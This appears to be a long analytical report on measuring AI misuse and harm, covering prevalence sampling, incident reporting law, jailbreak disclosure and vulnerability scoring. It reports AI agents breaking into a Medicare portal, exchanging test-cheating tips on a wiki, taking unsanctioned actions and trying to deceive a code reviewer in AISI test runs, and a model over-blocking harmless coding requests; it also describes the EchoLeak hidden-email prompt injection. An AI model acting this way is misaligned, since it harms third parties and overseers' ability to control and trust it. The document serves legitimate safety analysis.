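Social media platforms faced the same problem with hate speech and other forbidden posts. The number of removals could rise because users posted more forbidden content or because the platforms' software got better at finding it. Prevalence sampling avoids this problem by estimating how often users see forbidden content, whether or not anybody reports it.

Prevalence is the share of views in which the content breaks the platform's rules. To estimate it, the platform draws a random sample of views, and reviewers check the content in each one. Sampling views instead of posts gives more weight to posts that are viewed more often. Facebook used this method to estimate that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 content views in the third quarter of 2020 were of hate speech.

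A developer could sample conversations with a model in the same way, but serious misuse is probably much rarer than hate speech on Facebook. The sample needed to estimate a share p within a relative margin r, with 95% confidence, is roughly

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × r²)

If one conversation in 10,000 involves misuse and the developer wants to estimate that rate to within 20%, it needs a sample of about 960,000 conversations. People could not read that many. A model could, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, it would produce about 9,600 false alarms alongside fewer than 100 real cases.

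Sampling suspicious conversations more heavily makes the task manageable. Suppose a classifier flags 100,000 of 100 million conversations. Reviewers read 2,000 of those flagged and find misuse in 200, or 10%, which implies about 10,000 cases in the flagged group. They also read 20,000 of the unflagged conversations and find two cases. Each conversation in this second sample represents about 5,000 unflagged ones, so the two cases imply roughly another 10,000. The estimated total is 20,000, or two in every 10,000 conversations.

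The second part of that estimate is very uncertain, because two cases in the sample are compatible with anywhere from about 1,200 to 36,000 cases in the whole unflagged group. Still, the estimate shows that the classifier may be missing half of the misuse, which a count of flagged conversations could not reveal.

Single conversations may also be the wrong thing to sample. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 split their work into small requests that each looked legitimate. A reviewer would have been more likely to recognise the operation from several weeks of one account's activity. That kind of review requires the developer to keep records for weeks, but under some business customers' contracts it keeps none. The developer also cannot sample activity from models that people download and run themselves.

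OpenAI has published something close to a prevalence estimate for one kind of danger. In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users OpenAI claimed at the time. The figure doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT helped or harmed.

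This gap is wider for models than for social media. Seeing a hateful post may itself be harmful, but someone who obtains malware from a chatbot has not yet hurt anybody. A prevalence estimate for model use would mostly count harmful outputs, though ones given to real users instead of testers. To measure harm more directly, researchers would have to find out what happened after a sample of the worst cases, probably with help from the police or the victims' insurers.

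### Studying conversations without reading them

Reading random conversations invades the privacy of users who have done nothing wrong. Goldstein and Sastry suggest monitoring some groups more closely than others, such as suspicious accounts, or all accounts in the weeks around an election. The developer can still estimate prevalence from such a sample if it knows each conversation's chance of selection and corrects for it.

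Developers can also use a model to read conversations. Anthropic described a system that does this, Clio, in December 2024. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The system then groups similar conversations, discards groups with too few users, and has a model write a description of each remaining group. Analysts see the descriptions instead of the conversations. Anthropic tried Clio on a million conversations. It also reported that Clio had helped it find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines.

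Clio works well for finding common uses and coordinated abuse. It is a poor way to look for one person planning a massacre, because the rule that protects individuals' privacy also removes rare conversations. Its summaries may also contain mistakes. A developer could use a system like this to find broad patterns and have people review only a small random sample and the accounts that its classifiers flag.

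Outsiders would still have to trust the result. Goldstein and Sastry noted in 2024 that no third party verified whether developers' monitoring catches particular kinds of misuse. An auditor could do part of that verification by labelling a random subset of the same conversations on the developer's premises, without taking any away.

### Eighty-three days

Nobody at Services Australia noticed the intruder in the Medicare portal. OpenAI found the breach only because the July attack on Hugging Face led it to review its models' earlier activity. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, reconstructs the events from emails and messages the government released in November 2026.

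| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

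OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. The agency first rated the incident as low-impact.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Its account was still inaccurate after the wait. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister eight days later repeated this. But on 28 September, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

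Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach might not have been discovered without the email. By then, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and was using its own models for much of the reading. Few organisations could afford a search on that scale, and only the developer had the records.

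Because of such delays, the latest figures in any incident count are too low. A total for the second quarter of 2026, published in July, would have left out the Medicare breach. Epidemiologists correct for late reports by estimating the share of cases that usually becomes known within a given time. If 40% of incidents become known within three months and researchers know of 12 from the last quarter, the corrected estimate is 30. The correction works only if delays stay roughly constant and databases record when an event happened, when somebody discovered it and when the public learned of it.

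The correction does nothing for incidents that nobody ever discovers. Researchers can sometimes estimate their number from two separate lists, a method that ecologists use to count animals. If a developer's log review finds 80 intrusions, the victims' own security teams find 50, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

80 × 50 / 20 = 200

The two lists together contain 110 different intrusions, so about 90 of the estimated 200 remain undiscovered. The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make an intrusion more likely to appear on the other. In practice, clumsy intrusions are easier for everyone to find, which inflates the overlap, so the true total would probably be higher than 200.

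Even if outsiders get better at detection, developers still need to act on what they see themselves. According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw the message board in May, but the leaders responsible for the response in July did not know about it.

### Tracing an event to a model

In another case, people could see the damage before they knew which company's model had caused it. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how agents spent about two months using a little-visited programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating in tests. Independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and the activity stopped soon after visits that the researchers linked to the company. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

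Culprits rarely identify themselves, and even a careful investigation may find an internet address but not the person using it. The best evidence usually comes from matching a victim's records with a developer's, such as by finding the same command in both at the same second. A database could mark each case as confirmed by such records, probable, or only alleged, so that readers can see whether a trend depends on the cases with the weakest evidence.

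A model can be shown to have contributed to a harm without being its only cause. The Medicare portal breach required both OpenAI's agent and a flaw in the agency's software that let outsiders run commands without a password. A count of harms involving AI can include the breach without settling how to divide the blame.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

As far as anyone knows, no human attacker was trying to enter the Medicare portal that night, so the agent clearly caused that breach. It is harder to say whether Australia ended up worse off. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", and a criminal might have found the same flaw later. OpenAI's email led the agency to repair it.

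Investigators can seldom tell how much a model contributed to a single crime, but comparing groups may show its average contribution. Suppose a developer introduces a safeguard against scams in one country a year earlier than in another. The figures, again invented, are reported fraud losses per 100,000 people.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the safeguard | $400,000 | $440,000 | +$40,000 |
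| Country without it | $420,000 | $540,000 | +$120,000 |

The comparison with the second country suggests that the safeguard prevented $80,000 of losses per 100,000 people. Losses rose in both countries, so a simple comparison over time would suggest that the safeguard had failed. The $80,000 estimate assumes that, without the safeguard, losses would have risen by the same amount in both countries. Fraudsters also work across borders, and those who encounter the safeguard may switch to another model.

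A developer could improve on this by choosing at random which countries receive the safeguard first. It would have to justify leaving some people less protected for a while, although developers often introduce features gradually anyway. Such a comparison is impossible for rare disasters because there are too few events.

### What companies keep to themselves

Most of these remedies require data that only the developer has, and the results may embarrass it. Developers have the same conflict of interest over reports of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that outside researchers often have nowhere to send a dangerous finding. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply.

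According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, researchers must be accepted onto a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks requires no such agreement and lets researchers publish once the timing is agreed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws.

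The developers also grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, since they like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing. The two are not neutral either, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs an organisation that developers hire to test their models, but anyone can check the terms they describe.

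Some of developers' reasons for secrecy are good. A working jailbreak is dangerous until the developer has fixed it, and transcripts contain users' private information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that jailbreaks pose this danger but think a limited delay before disclosure would deal with it, as it long has in cybersecurity. Google says it leaves jailbreaks out of its programme because fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". That may explain why Google would not promise a quick repair, but it doesn't explain why the company should not receive reports of jailbreaks.

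Legal scholars have warned that a company's written record of a danger could later help a victim prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this risk also gives developers a reason to ignore reports, though they have no direct evidence that any developer has ignored one because of it.

One proposal is for an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by one set of criteria, and inform every affected developer. It would publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were, and how long the developer took to fix them. The time to a fix would be especially useful because it depends mostly on the developer. The number of jailbreaks would be harder to interpret because a popular model attracts more researchers, and the total number of attempts is unknown. The fix times would show how long the public had been exposed to a known weakness, but none of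 these figures would count harm.

### What the law requires

Governments have begun to require reports, but they define reportable harm narrowly.

| Rules | What developers must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025 |
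| California's SB 53 | Theft of a model or loss of control over it that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, under rules modelled closely on California's | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The deception clause applies only if the model's behaviour shows that such a risk has materially increased. Under these definitions, neither the Medicare breach nor most fraud would probably have been reportable. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed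 so far would not cover events like the hijacking of the wiki.

The European definition is wider because it includes serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. Little of this information reaches the public. California exempts individual reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027.

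OpenAI has meanwhile set its own rules for disclosure. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, lets any employee propose a case. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify another organisation, have no deadline. The Medicare breach would presumably have counted as complex.

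A legal deadline would have only partly helped in that case. If the law had required OpenAI to notify Services Australia within 15 days of documenting the breach, its email would have arrived by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The 54 days before that would have passed anyway, because a deadline that starts with discovery gives a company no reason to look for breaches. A duty to review agents' activity regularly would address that part of the delay.

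Australia intends to go further and require companies to report misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, under a law it plans to introduce in 2027, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a requirement to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

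The government is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Penalising companies for incidents may discourage them from looking closely for failures, even though penalties for hiding incidents give them a reason to report what they find. If the law is also meant to produce reliable counts, it should treat a company that finds and reports its own failure much more leniently than one that waits for a victim or a journalist to find it.

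## Can security research wait for recorded harm?

Even a perfect reporting law produces records only after something has gone wrong. This may be acceptable for frequent, minor harms, because a developer can learn from the early cases and prevent later ones. For rare and severe harms, the first case may be the disaster that researchers hoped to prevent. Gleave estimates that safeguards take about a year to build, so a developer that started work after the first attack with an AI-designed pathogen would leave the public exposed for that long.

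The usual reply is that researchers who never compare their forecasts with events could spend years on a danger that doesn't exist. In Hong and colleagues' trial, far fewer novices finished the laboratory tasks than biology experts had expected, and the experts learned of their mistake only because someone ran the trial.

### What zero recorded events shows

Suppose a developer checks a million uses of a model and finds no serious harm. If each use leads to harm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of finding none in n uses is

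(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, the developer would have found at least one case more than 95% of the time. For large n, the solution is approximately

p = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A million uses without harm therefore leave an upper bound of about three harms per million, so a billion uses could still lead to 3,000. Lowering the bound to one per billion would take three billion uses without harm.

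This calculation assumes that the developer would notice every harm. If it notices only one in ten, the bound rises to 30 per million. Also, most of the million uses probably come from people who don't want to hurt anyone. If only 100 of them were serious attempts at misuse, zero recorded harms is compatible with a success rate of up to 3% per attempt.

For disasters, it makes more sense to count years than uses. ChatGPT was released roughly four years ago. With no disaster in four years, we can rule out only annual probabilities above about 53% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/4)). The true probability may be tiny, but four years is too short a period to establish that, and the models have changed a great deal in that time.

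### How software security uses evidence of attacks

People who protect ordinary software don't wait for harm. Companies and researchers publish the flaws they find in a shared list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), often with a fix. Most of these flaws are never used in a known attack. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, CIRCL's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs* (a page run by Luxembourg's computer emergency team), and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

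| Count | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | about 47,800 | 2025 |
| Flaws published | about 100,900 | 2026, to 21 November |
| Flaws with first evidence of exploitation | 495 | January to June 2026 |
| Flaws on the US government's list of exploited flaws | 1,713 | Total on 17 September 2026 |

The 495 newly exploited flaws equal 1.4% of the number published in the same six months, though many of the exploited flaws date from earlier years. In about 23% of cases, attacks had begun by the day of publication. Across all 495 flaws, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days. Defenders therefore usually have some warning, but they cannot repair everything at once, so they need to know what to repair first.

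The *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists flaws that attackers have used. A flaw does not qualify just because someone has scanned for it or demonstrated an attack on it. In October 2026, CISA added flaws in products from Palo Alto Networks and Cisco and gave federal agencies three days to deal with them, according to Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026). The evidence of attacks made the repairs urgent, but both companies had found the flaws without it, through their own checks, and had fixes for most affected versions.

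A directive that CISA (2026) issued in June requires agencies to consider evidence of use along with whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack would give them.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit each published flaw in the next 30 days. *The EPSS Model*, published by FIRST, the association of security teams that hosts the project, describes how the developers train a model to relate information about each flaw to daily evidence of attacks. They measure the model's performance, adjust it, and use it to produce new estimates every day.

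Researchers can therefore check the forecasts against events. If 1,000 flaws each have a score of 2%, we would expect attackers to try to exploit about 20 of them within 30 days. If they try 60, the scores are too low, and the developers can correct them. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, which helped create the system, reports results from a test of how well EPSS ranks exploited flaws above the rest. Random guessing would score about 0.025 on this test, and a perfect forecast would score 1. The version released in June 2026 scored 0.633, up from 0.514 for the previous version on the same data. The company tested its own product, but EPSS scores are public, so others can check them.

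A flaw on CISA's KEV list can have a low EPSS score. CIRCL calculates that 51% of the flaws on the list have an EPSS score of at least 0.5, while 3% score below 0.01. Those low scores may be correct, since attackers may not use a flaw this month that they used years ago. CISA can also list a flaw long after it became public. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns of Six Exploited Flaws in Microsoft, Linux and Citrix* reports that in August 2026 CISA added two flaws from 2015.

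Neither EPSS nor KEV measures harm. Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to EPSS* explains that EPSS relies on network traffic that matches a known attack, whether or not the attack works. A KEV listing doesn't include the number of victims, which may be very small. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of all known exploited flaws never appeared in attacks on more than 0.02% of organisations. CISA's KEV list is also incomplete. VulnCheck saw attackers exploit 61 of its 495 flaws on decoy machines it runs, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

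Even so, we can use this limited evidence to test a warning. In April 2026, Anthropic warned that finding flaws with AI could help attackers hijack systems and steal data. The number of published flaws then rose steeply. Over the first half of the year, 45% more flaws were published than in the previous six months, but only 10% more were newly exploited. VulnCheck could confirm attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general.

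VulnCheck concludes that the danger has been real but modest so far, and that people have overhyped it. This fairly describes those six months, but it doesn't refute the warning. Exploitation often comes months after publication, and defenders may have fixed some flaws before anyone attacked them. The 1,061 flaws also include only those that people reported, and an attacker who finds a flaw with AI would keep it secret.

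### Where models differ from software

Some AI security problems fit the existing system for tracking software flaws. VulnCheck counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026. Attackers broke into Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and stole credentials. Flaws like these can have a CVE number, a fix and a place on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities.

Jailbreaks are harder to list than software flaws, which affect particular versions of a program and can be fixed. The same jailbreak can be worded in many ways, and blocking one wording may leave the others working. It is unclear whether two similar prompts should count as one flaw or two, so a statement such as "1.4% of jailbreaks lead to attacks" would have no clear meaning.

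Hosted AI models are also repaired differently from software that customers run themselves. Thousands of organisations run their own copies of a Cisco product and can use CISA's list to decide which fix to install first. The developer of a hosted model can change it for everyone at once, so its customers need such a list less. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can change all the copies at once.

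EPSS also has far more data than a forecast of model misuse would have. It draws on more than 318,000 published flaws and daily records of attacks, which security firms can detect on their own equipment. Evidence of model misuse is mostly in developers' private logs, and there are too few confirmed cases to train a similar forecast. Frequent scams might eventually supply enough data, but attacks with biological weapons would be too rare. EPSS's predictions can be checked against attacks recorded over the following 30 days, while a forecast of biological attacks would have no cases to check against.

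Outcomes have never fully measured security, even for ordinary software. *On AI Security* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that describes how the field moved over 30 years from attacking finished programs towards judging how developers build them. The report recommends a similar approach for AI but warns that it still won't produce a "security meter".

### EchoLeak, a serious flaw without known victims

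In June 2025, Microsoft published an advisory about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and documents. Aim Security, the company that discovered the flaw, called it EchoLeak. An attacker could send a victim an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot could follow them, gather private data and send it to the attacker without the victim clicking on anything.

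*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, explains that the attack got past several defences, including a filter meant to catch prompt injections and a restriction on which websites could receive data. The researchers had shown nearly the whole path from email to theft, so there was little doubt that the attack would work.

Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed its hosted service and reported no known attacks on customers. Researchers who waited for known victims would have had no reason to study the flaw.

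The absence of known victims is hard to interpret without the number of attackers who knew of the Copilot flaw and tried to use it. If nobody did, a count of zero victims doesn't show what would have happened if Microsoft had left the flaw open. Copilot's many harmless uses can't stand in for the number of attempts, because they don't show how often the attack would have succeeded.

Some thefts might also have gone unnoticed. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to a user's Gmail. Stolen data would have left from the service's own servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring might have recorded nothing. There is no evidence of victims in that case either, but the victims' own records could not have settled whether there were any. The company running such a service can search its logs, so Microsoft's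 statement about EchoLeak is more informative than a lack of reports from its customers.

A statement that nobody has exploited a flaw can also go out of date. Cisco knew of no attacks when it disclosed a critical flaw in its Expressway products at the end of October 2026, but CISA has since added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, as Inside IT's *Kritische Lücke in Cisco Expressway wird angegriffen* reports. This is less of a worry with EchoLeak because Microsoft's fix covered every customer, though it remains uncertain whether anyone exploited the flaw before then.

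### Near misses in 122 test runs

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are usually more common than injuries, so researchers can learn from them sooner. They are also real events, which makes them better evidence than a forecast based only on expert opinion. A count of near misses is more useful when researchers know how many times one could have happened.

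The *Incident Report* from the UK institute AISI (July 2026) describes a test in which agents based on seven models had to solve a cyber security challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person reviewing changes, who rejected the code.

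| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

AISI found no resulting harm, though a few actions had limited effects outside the test. This is only moderately reassuring because, even if the 19 actions had been independent, finding no harm would be compatible with up to 15% of such actions causing it. AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. The rate of zero for the other five models is also uncertain, since 44 uneventful runs are compatible with a rate of up to about 7%.

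All these percentages are less certain than they look because the actions were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It left behind accounts and materials that later agents found and used, so one run could make an unsanctioned action more likely in the next. Ten runs therefore provide less evidence than ten independent decisions to attack someone.

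The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. Nobody had told the agents not to target real people. AISI is unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real.

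The results show that these models can attack strangers without anyone asking them to, but not that 8% of deployed agents will do so. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the attacks, because some agents attacked even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a reason to investigate Mythos 5 further, but because the runs were linked, it is a poor basis for ranking the two models.

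There is also good reason to think such near misses can turn into harm. The breach of Hugging Face that same month began in a similar cyber test with reduced safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two testing organisations described further incidents on the same day as AISI's report, and that some of the models' attempts to compromise outside systems had succeeded.

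A developer could estimate how often deployed agents do this by searching its logs of ordinary use for the same kinds of action. Even if the rate were 10,000 times lower than in AISI's test, a million runs would contain about eight cases. If a careful search of a million typical runs found none, the upper bound on the rate would be three per million, roughly 27,000 times lower than in the test.

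## The Claude Fable 5 suspension and the rating of jailbreaks

In June 2026, the US government considered a jailbreak of an AI model serious enough to restrict the model immediately, three days after it went on sale. Nobody had reported any harm from the jailbreak, and Anthropic, the model's developer, came to regard it as minor. The dispute prompted AI companies to draft scales for rating how severe a jailbreak is.

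### From release to return

Anthropic released two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general sale with the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied.

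Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, the order covered even Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

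The order relied on export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says this was the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation and advises other developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

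On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

### The case for acting quickly

The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS adds that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model and that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

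Officials had good reason to worry about the abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards, so a technique for bypassing them might give strangers those abilities. On 12 June, nobody outside the companies could easily tell how far the technique went. If it went far, each day of testing would have given attackers another day to use it, and any theft, unlike a suspension, could not be reversed.

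The UK institute AISI had also jailbroken Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and extended the attack to longer tasks with tools within days, according to CNAS, which cites the document Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic maintained at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

The order was poorly matched to the danger, though. A ban on foreign nationals leaves American criminals free to use the model, and this one protected against them only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals. Anthropic also said at the time that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. If so, the company probably could not have repaired the safeguard immediately, although it could have disabled access.

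### What the other models could do

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report and evidence with the government and Amazon. It also tried the same tasks on other models and found that many less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work.

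Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security newsletter article, cites Katie Moussouris as taking a similar view. Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first programme to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, said on a podcast that she had reviewed parts of the Amazon report, so her opinion is better informed than most outside comment. Defenders look for flaws so they can repair them, and a request to find flaws in code reads much the same whether a defender or an attacker sends it.

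The organisations that knew the evidence best all had a stake in how others interpreted it. Anthropic was losing business, and the government had to justify an unprecedented order. Amazon had conflicting interests because it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, but also develops its own models.

Anthropic's comparison is plausible, and anyone with the report could check it on publicly available models. But the company does not give the number of attempts or the success rates, and a model that finds a flaw once in 50 tries is less useful to an attacker than one that finds it immediately. Finding a flaw is also easier when the tester already knows which code contains one.

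The comparison also covers only the flaws in the report. It doesn't show whether the same technique would have made Fable 5 find much harder flaws in other software, which matters more for national security. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but doesn't describe how it established this.

The exploit code is harder to dismiss than the list of flaws. In a later post, Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Dual-use activities are useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic classes finding a flaw that other models can also find as low-risk, but it classes developing exploits as high-risk, with no exception for exploits that other models can write. By this standard, Fable 5 probably should have refused to write the code. However, a simple demonstration may be far from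 a usable attack, so the failure may still have had little practical importance.

### One finding under four measures

The measures discussed in earlier sections give different verdicts on the Amazon finding.

| Measure | What it would examine | Verdict on the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | Whether Fable 5 did something its safeguards should block | A failure, apparently a narrow one |
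| Attacker's gain | What an attacker could do with it that other tools do not allow | Little or nothing, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Damage to a working system | What happens when someone runs the exploit on a copy of the software | Unknown without details of the software and the code |
| Recorded harm | Break-ins or losses traced to the technique | None reported |

Counting harmful outputs supports the government's concern most directly, because researchers had bypassed a safeguard on an exceptionally capable model. But it does little to show how urgent the concern was. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a July test. This fits the view that the June finding was narrow, though FAR.AI probably ran its test after Anthropic had strengthened the model's safeguards.

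Anthropic's defence relied on how much an attacker gained. This is the right measure for deciding whether a suspension protects anyone, because an attacker who could get the same help from Haiku 4.5 lost nothing when Fable 5 went offline. The absence of recorded harm barely supports either side, since the public had access to the model for only three days.

Testers could have measured damage by rebuilding the affected software and running the code against it, much as BountyBench does with known flaws. This would have shown whether the code stole data, crashed a program or did nothing. That evidence would have been useful on 12 June, and getting it would not have required agreement on whether the original request was legitimate.

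### The cost of the repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the remaining answers may be too vague to help an attacker. Researchers from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The drawback is that Fable 5 now blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin, and had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. With this margin, a slightly successful jailbreak may get a harmless request through instead of a dangerous one. Anthropic places all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June in this minor category.

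Anthropic doesn't say how many more requests the new classifier blocks. Even a small increase can affect many people, because harmless requests greatly outnumber attacks. If 10 in a million coding requests used the reported technique, and the new classifier blocked all 10 along with an extra 0.5% of the harmless ones, it would block about 5,000 more harmless requests, or 500 for each attack. That could be worthwhile if the attacks would have caused serious damage, but not if they would have achieved nothing new.

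*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained within days of the change that the model was refusing basic biology questions and had become more restrictive about code. Resilient Cyber's writer was using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks when a classifier interrupted and switched him to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic routinely passes blocked Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8. This makes a block less disruptive for a programmer, who still gets an answer from a good model. But it also weakens the case for the new classifier, since Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and might refuse. If it doesn't, someone using the Amazon technique on the same software could get much the same result as before. The new classifier would then be worthwhile mainly if the technique could have gotten Fable 5 to do something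 harder, which Anthropic says it did not.

A refusal can slow a security team's response to an attack, as Hugging Face's staff found in July. A severity rating could help developers prevent some of these delays by helping them decide which jailbreaks are worth blocking even if some legitimate users are refused too.

### The software scale behind the ratings

Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof doesn't show how hard the successful prompts are to find, so a safeguard may still be strong enough in practice. If every model has some jailbreak, the existence of one cannot by itself justify taking a model offline.

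Software security has long had a scale for sorting serious flaws from minor ones, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and Anthropic cites it as a model. CVSS gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the basic score combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with what a successful attack does to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. If the effects stay within the affected program, the formula is

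score = exploitability + impact

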